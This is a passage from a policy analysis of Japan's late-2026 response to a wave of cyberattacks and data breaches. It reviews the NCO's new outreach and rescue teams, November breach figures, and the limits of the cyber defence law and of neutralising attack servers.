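| Amend the 2025 Act to gather more information | New law | Study ordered on 6 November; no bill or date announced |
| Use domestic communications data | New law | Proposed by the LDP; under government study on 2 December |
| Reports from core infrastructure operators within hours | A ministerial order, if made binding | Target set on 6 November; no rule change announced |
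| NCO analysis of suspicious traffic to private companies | Agreements with companies, or a new law if compulsory | Study ordered |
| Rules on risky IT suppliers | Not yet clear | Study ordered, led by the National Security Secretariat |
| Stricter guidelines on protecting personal data | Decision by the PPC | Planned for January 2027 |
| Security information in annual securities reports | Cabinet Office order | Proposed by the LDP |
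| Compulsory My Number cards | New law | Proposed by the LDP; the government is promoting voluntary use |
| Data protection rules for telecoms carriers | Not yet clear | Under study; report due around summer 2027 |
| Restrictions on access by carriers | Not yet clear | Under study |
| Revision of the AI law | New law | Under review since late October |
| Interception of communications for national security | New law | Proposed by the LDP in July |
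| Remote analysis of devices by the police | New law | Enacted by 2 December, separately from the response to the attacks |

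## What had been carried out by early December, and how the defences held up

Only one of the new teams that ministers promised on 6 November had definitely started work by early December. The NCO launched its outreach team on 27 November, just within the deadline. Several of the others were not due until March 2027. Meanwhile, companies continued to announce leaks.

### The outreach team

Jiji Press reported in *Japan Govt Launches Unit to Advise Firms on Cyber Threats* (2026) that the team's few dozen officials will use intelligence from private companies and friendly countries. They will approach companies that have suffered damage and those that seem likely to be attacked next.

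Toshiharu Furukawa, the minister for cybersecurity, told reporters that the officials will ask about suspicious emails, faults in websites or other systems, and whether the organisation looks for vulnerabilities and manages them. They will then give advice and help to arrange threat hunting. 日本時事新聞 reported that it was still unclear whether the officials would search for intruders themselves or find somebody else to do it.

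If a foreign agency told the NCO that an attack server had begun probing the websites of Japanese ticket sellers, the team could call the largest sellers that day and ask them to check their logs for the server's address. This would be much more useful to the sellers than the general alerts of October.

The team can reach only a small number of companies. If it has 40 members working in pairs, and each pair deals with two companies a week, it will reach about 2,000 companies in a year, fewer than the about 2,200 that suffered breaches after a single attack in November on Plaid's KARTE service. Furukawa said a bigger team would be difficult, partly because the organisations it contacts need staff of their own to work with it. That need also means the team will be least useful to companies with no technical staff.

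The government has not published how it chooses whom to contact, whether a company can refuse, what happens to the findings, or how a company can check that a caller really is from the NCO. On 1 December 日本時事新聞 found no mention of the team on the front page or news list of the NCO's website. The NCO itself had warned in October that attackers sometimes pretend to be protecting people against cyberattacks, as Hürriyet Daily News reported, so a careful manager might well hang up on a stranger who offers to check the company's systems. A published number that companies could call back would solve most of the problem.

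### The other promises

| Measure | Deadline | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Outreach team | End of November 2026 | In operation since 27 November |
| "Top gun" testing team at IPA | End of November 2026 | Launch unconfirmed |
| Threat-hunting manual and detection tools | Around the end of 2026 | Promised |
| Revised PPC guidelines | January 2027 | Planned |
| AI checks of government systems | March 2027 | Funded |
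| Secretariat for the public-private rescue squad | March 2027 | Planned |
| Joint response team | March 2027 | Planned |

Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, had announced the IPA team on 23 October, according to 日本時事新聞's *経産相、IPAにホワイトハッカーチームを11月中に設置へ* (2026). Four days later he said it was not intended for active cyber defence, so it will not target attackers' servers.

The March deadline for the rescue squad applies only to setting up a secretariat, which the government wants in place as early as possible. Specialists might not be ready to travel to victims by then. The squad will go only where a victim has asked for help and officials consider the case necessary and urgent.

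The government made a firmer commitment on the joint response team, promising that it would be operating by March. The team will include officials from the NCO, the police, the SDF and the ministry that supervises the victim's industry, and it will need the victim's consent. One aim is to spare victims from answering the same questions from several agencies.

The government will give the threat-hunting tools to companies that can search their own networks, distributing them through the public-private council. Other companies can ask for help, and the police and the SDF may then carry out or support a search, with the NCO coordinating. The SDF can therefore help inside a private company's network when invited, although its legal power to disable attack servers does not extend to protecting most companies.

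### Breaches in November and early December

MM Research Institute counted 237 data breaches in November, the best available figure for the month. The count cannot show whether the wave had slowed since October, because the PPC's figures stop at 16 October and count companies' reports, and one attack can produce hundreds of reports.

More than a fifth of November's breaches were at companies that provide cloud services to other businesses. Some of the largest leaks reported by early November had also come through suppliers. News On Japan's *Japan to Establish Cyber Rescue Team to Combat Rising Cyberattacks* gives these figures, most of them for possible leaks:

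| Company | Business | Scale | In one of the 2025 Act's 15 sectors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arara | Email delivery for other companies | 77 million email address records | Probably not |
| Adventure | Travel booking | 14.64 million sets of personal data | No |
| Daiichikosho | Karaoke | 8.72 million customers | No |
| Nojima | Electronics shops | 7 million customer records | No |
| Bookoff | Second-hand shops | 6.43 million customers | No |
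| JR East | Railway | 6.09 million accounts | Yes |
| @cosme | Cosmetics website | 3 million users | No |
| JR Kyushu | Railway | 1.3 million accounts | Yes |
| Suntory | Drinks | 90,000 people | No |

The JR East figure is much higher than the 1.67 million email addresses Martins reported, possibly because the two figures come from different stages of the investigation or from different incidents. News On Japan links the possible leaks at both railways to the ransomware attack on IDC Frontier. By mid-October, IDC Frontier had found no confirmed sign of stolen customer data.

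On 1 December the news app SmartNews expanded an earlier announcement and warned that users' phone numbers and other details might have leaked, according to a headline in 日本時事新聞. Companies often take time to learn the size of a leak, so the November figures may rise too.

### Whether the programme covered the companies that were hit

The Act's main duties and protections did not cover most of the victims. Of those in the table, only the two railways are in a sector that the Act covers. For railways, the Act is meant to keep the trains running, but these two may have lost customer accounts through a supplier.

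The wider standards the government adopted in July would have made little difference to this, because they also leave out shops, karaoke bars and travel websites.

The government could extend some of the legal duties to companies that store or send data for hundreds of others. Arara and Plaid show how many businesses one such supplier can affect. There is a reasonable case for keeping the duties narrow, since the NCO would struggle to supervise every company with a customer database and small firms would struggle with the paperwork, but these suppliers are a much smaller group.

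Anderson and colleagues give another reason to look beyond essential services. Japan's manufacturers are important to the world's technology supply chain, and the country has the second-largest pool of savings in the world, so both attract hackers. The Act covers large banks, but an important component maker can fall outside all 15 sectors.

The emergency package covers more kinds of company than the Act. The outreach team can contact a karaoke company as well as a power company, and the rescue squad can help either, but neither team can force a company to do anything.

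### How quickly information reached the NCO

In October the NCO could send information out faster than it could collect it. It sent out a warning for companies about the PHP flaws in under two days, but it depended largely on other organisations to find out how the attackers were working.

Artex is the clearest example. GMO Internet Group's security unit published its evidence on 19 October. The NCO alerted businesses to attackers' probable use of AI 17 days later, on 5 November. Officials had reached that view in late October, but most companies had to learn about Artex from the news or from GMO.

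Takaichi wanted core infrastructure operators to report within hours, but this remained a target, and most other victims still had no duty to report to the NCO.

The October order for ministries to collect information from companies in every industry should help, but ministries had to set this up during the wave of attacks. The outreach team may get information faster from the companies it contacts, since officials can ask them by phone what they have seen. The government also plans to use what its response teams learn from victims to improve its analysis and advice. That will be valuable if the NCO can remove the victims' names and publish the technical details within a day or two, because attackers will have moved on by the time a full report is ready.

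### Whether disabling servers could stop these attackers

The power of access and neutralisation was available throughout the October wave, but on 26 October Takaichi still spoke of it only as an option. The police and the SDF have good reasons to keep any later operation secret, so a lack of announcements would be weak evidence that they had not used the power. The figures in the oversight commission's annual report should give outsiders their first indication of whether they had.

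The attacks that GMO described partly fit the typical case in the government's guideline, because some of the servers were used against only a few industries. The police can act only if an attack threatens serious enough harm to life, body or property, and it is less certain that stealing names and email addresses meets that condition. It is easier to argue that stealing scans of driving licences does.

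A criminal can replace a disabled server cheaply, and usually faster than the police can act against one abroad. Suppose a thief runs Artex on a rented machine abroad, and the police disable it on a Thursday. The thief can rent another that evening, install a saved copy of the program and continue with the same list of targets on Friday. To disable a server abroad, the police have to go through several bodies first, and even in an emergency they can skip only the wait for the oversight commission.

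The operation could still be worthwhile. A day's interruption gives the targets time to fix their websites if somebody warns them, and the server may hold a list of them. In South Korea, CrowdStrike learned a great deal from folders that the hacker had left open. Japan's operations would be similarly useful if the rules let officers use what they find to warn companies.

Neutralisation works better against equipment that attackers cannot easily replace, such as a large network of hijacked routers that took months to assemble. The US operation against Volt Typhoon targeted a network of this kind. A cooperative hosting company may be able to switch off a rented server faster than the police can neutralise it, and an arrest does more lasting damage than either. Disabling a server does not recover data that the attacker has already copied elsewhere.

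### Whether basic security improved at smaller firms

At the start of the emergency package, ministers wrote that many recent incidents involved failures of basic security: known flaws left unfixed, badly configured websites or weak security in app development. Either the company or its contractor could be at fault. They added that AI now lets attackers exploit such gaps quickly and on a large scale, according to 日本時事新聞.

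Small firms had more help available by the end of October. Besides the advice desks, the NCO's contacts page lists online consultations with a public agency for small businesses. Jxck thought an ordinary web business would most likely get its help from the helper squad.

Despite the new desk, there was little evidence by early December that small firms had become more secure. A fall in breaches would not prove that they had, because attackers might have turned to another country. Better measures would be how many small firms use two-factor authentication, how quickly they install urgent patches and how much old customer data they have deleted.

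The work of updating software was also increasing. Ten days after the PHP fixes, 日本時事新聞 reported that the US government had confirmed attacks using a flaw in Brotli, a program that compresses data. Node.js, which runs many web services, and the Linux operating system also needed updates. A small business might not know that it used any of these.

Even large companies found urgent repairs difficult. Mizuho Financial Group took emergency measures over the PHP flaws, Anderson and colleagues reported. The telecoms carrier SoftBank's work on the same flaws interrupted disaster and evacuation messages on its emergency alert service for 88 hours, until the evening of 26 October, according to 日本時事新聞. In May the government had advised operators to plan for such interruptions, which can put lives at risk when evacuation messages do not arrive.

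Many small firms depend mainly on their service suppliers for security, so the rise in breaches at these suppliers since the summer is discouraging. Attackers may have moved to better targets without the suppliers' security getting any worse, but shops still had their customers' data leaked. Bringing a few hundred suppliers up to a decent standard would probably protect more people than advising each small firm separately.

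### Whether Japan has the specialists

Japan has good security specialists, as private companies' investigations in the autumn showed, but too few for the work the government has planned. News On Japan says the shortage is worst at smaller companies, many of which have nobody who can investigate an attack or restore systems afterwards.

The government has not explained where it will find enough people. On 27 November, reporters asked Furukawa about the outreach team's members and its cooperation with the private sector. He gave the team's approximate size, but the published summary of the press conference includes no answer about the members' backgrounds or how the cooperation would work.

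Training will help later, but it will not produce an experienced investigator by March. On 13 November IPA and JPNIC, the organisation that manages internet addresses in Japan, agreed to work together on training people who maintain and defend networks. They will begin by exchanging information and teaching methods, and will consider how a beginner can progress to advanced work, according to 日本時事新聞's *IPAとJPNIC、技術研究で覚書* (2026).

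AI could reduce the shortage of specialists sooner, because a model that reads server logs or tests a booking page lets each specialist handle more cases. Somebody still has to decide whether to take a system offline and persuade its owner to agree. The new teams will need people who can do that as well as people who understand the software.

### A programme designed for other attacks

The experts who commented on Japan's defences disagreed about how bad things were. Tom Kellermann, who attributed many of the attacks to Russian-speaking criminals, told Anderson and colleagues that Japan was having an unusually dramatic rise in cybercrime. Other experts they cite blamed outdated systems. Anderson and colleagues still described Takaichi as trying to bring Japan's cyber defence up to the level of its peers, a goal the cabinet had set nearly four years earlier.

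Kellermann works for a unit of Trend Micro, which sells security software and is likely to gain customers when companies are frightened. Macnica, which employs Sejiyama, and GMO's security unit are also in the security business. That is a reason to be careful with their broader claims, particularly about who was responsible. But the PPC, which has no commercial interest, recorded a steep rise in reports, and ministers themselves blamed weak basic security.

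Jxck was more positive about the government. Bodies that worked separately used to be responsible for software flaws, telecoms, policing and defence, and the NCO now had the clear job of bringing them together. Jxck accepted that this was only coordination, but argued that no budget would work without it. The ministries would still have to divide the work, since no single office could handle attacks on this scale.

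The most serious criticism of the programme is that Japan designed it for foreign states attacking infrastructure, and then suffered a wave of data theft from shops, restaurants and websites. The usual defence is that the Act's main powers had taken effect only days before reports surged in October, and that some were not yet in force.

This is a good defence of the officials who had to run the new system, but a weaker one of the law, because some of the problems had nothing to do with timing. If the same wave came in October 2028, with every part of the Act in force and no amendments, the NCO would have a full register and might be able to trace an attack server through foreign traffic, provided it could show that the attack was serious enough. The police would have had two years' practice in disabling servers. But a car-rental company that lost millions of driving-licence scans would still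 have no duty under the Act to tell the NCO how the attacker got in, or to fix the website beforehand.

The criticism can also go too far, because the Act is meant above all to keep power, transport, banking and similar services running, and few of the autumn's attacks interrupted them. Japan therefore still does not know how well the new system would cope with the kind of attack it was designed for, such as an intrusion into the control systems of an electricity grid. It would be a mistake to weaken that system to pay for better protection of customer databases, because the hostile groups that worried the government in 2022 still exist.
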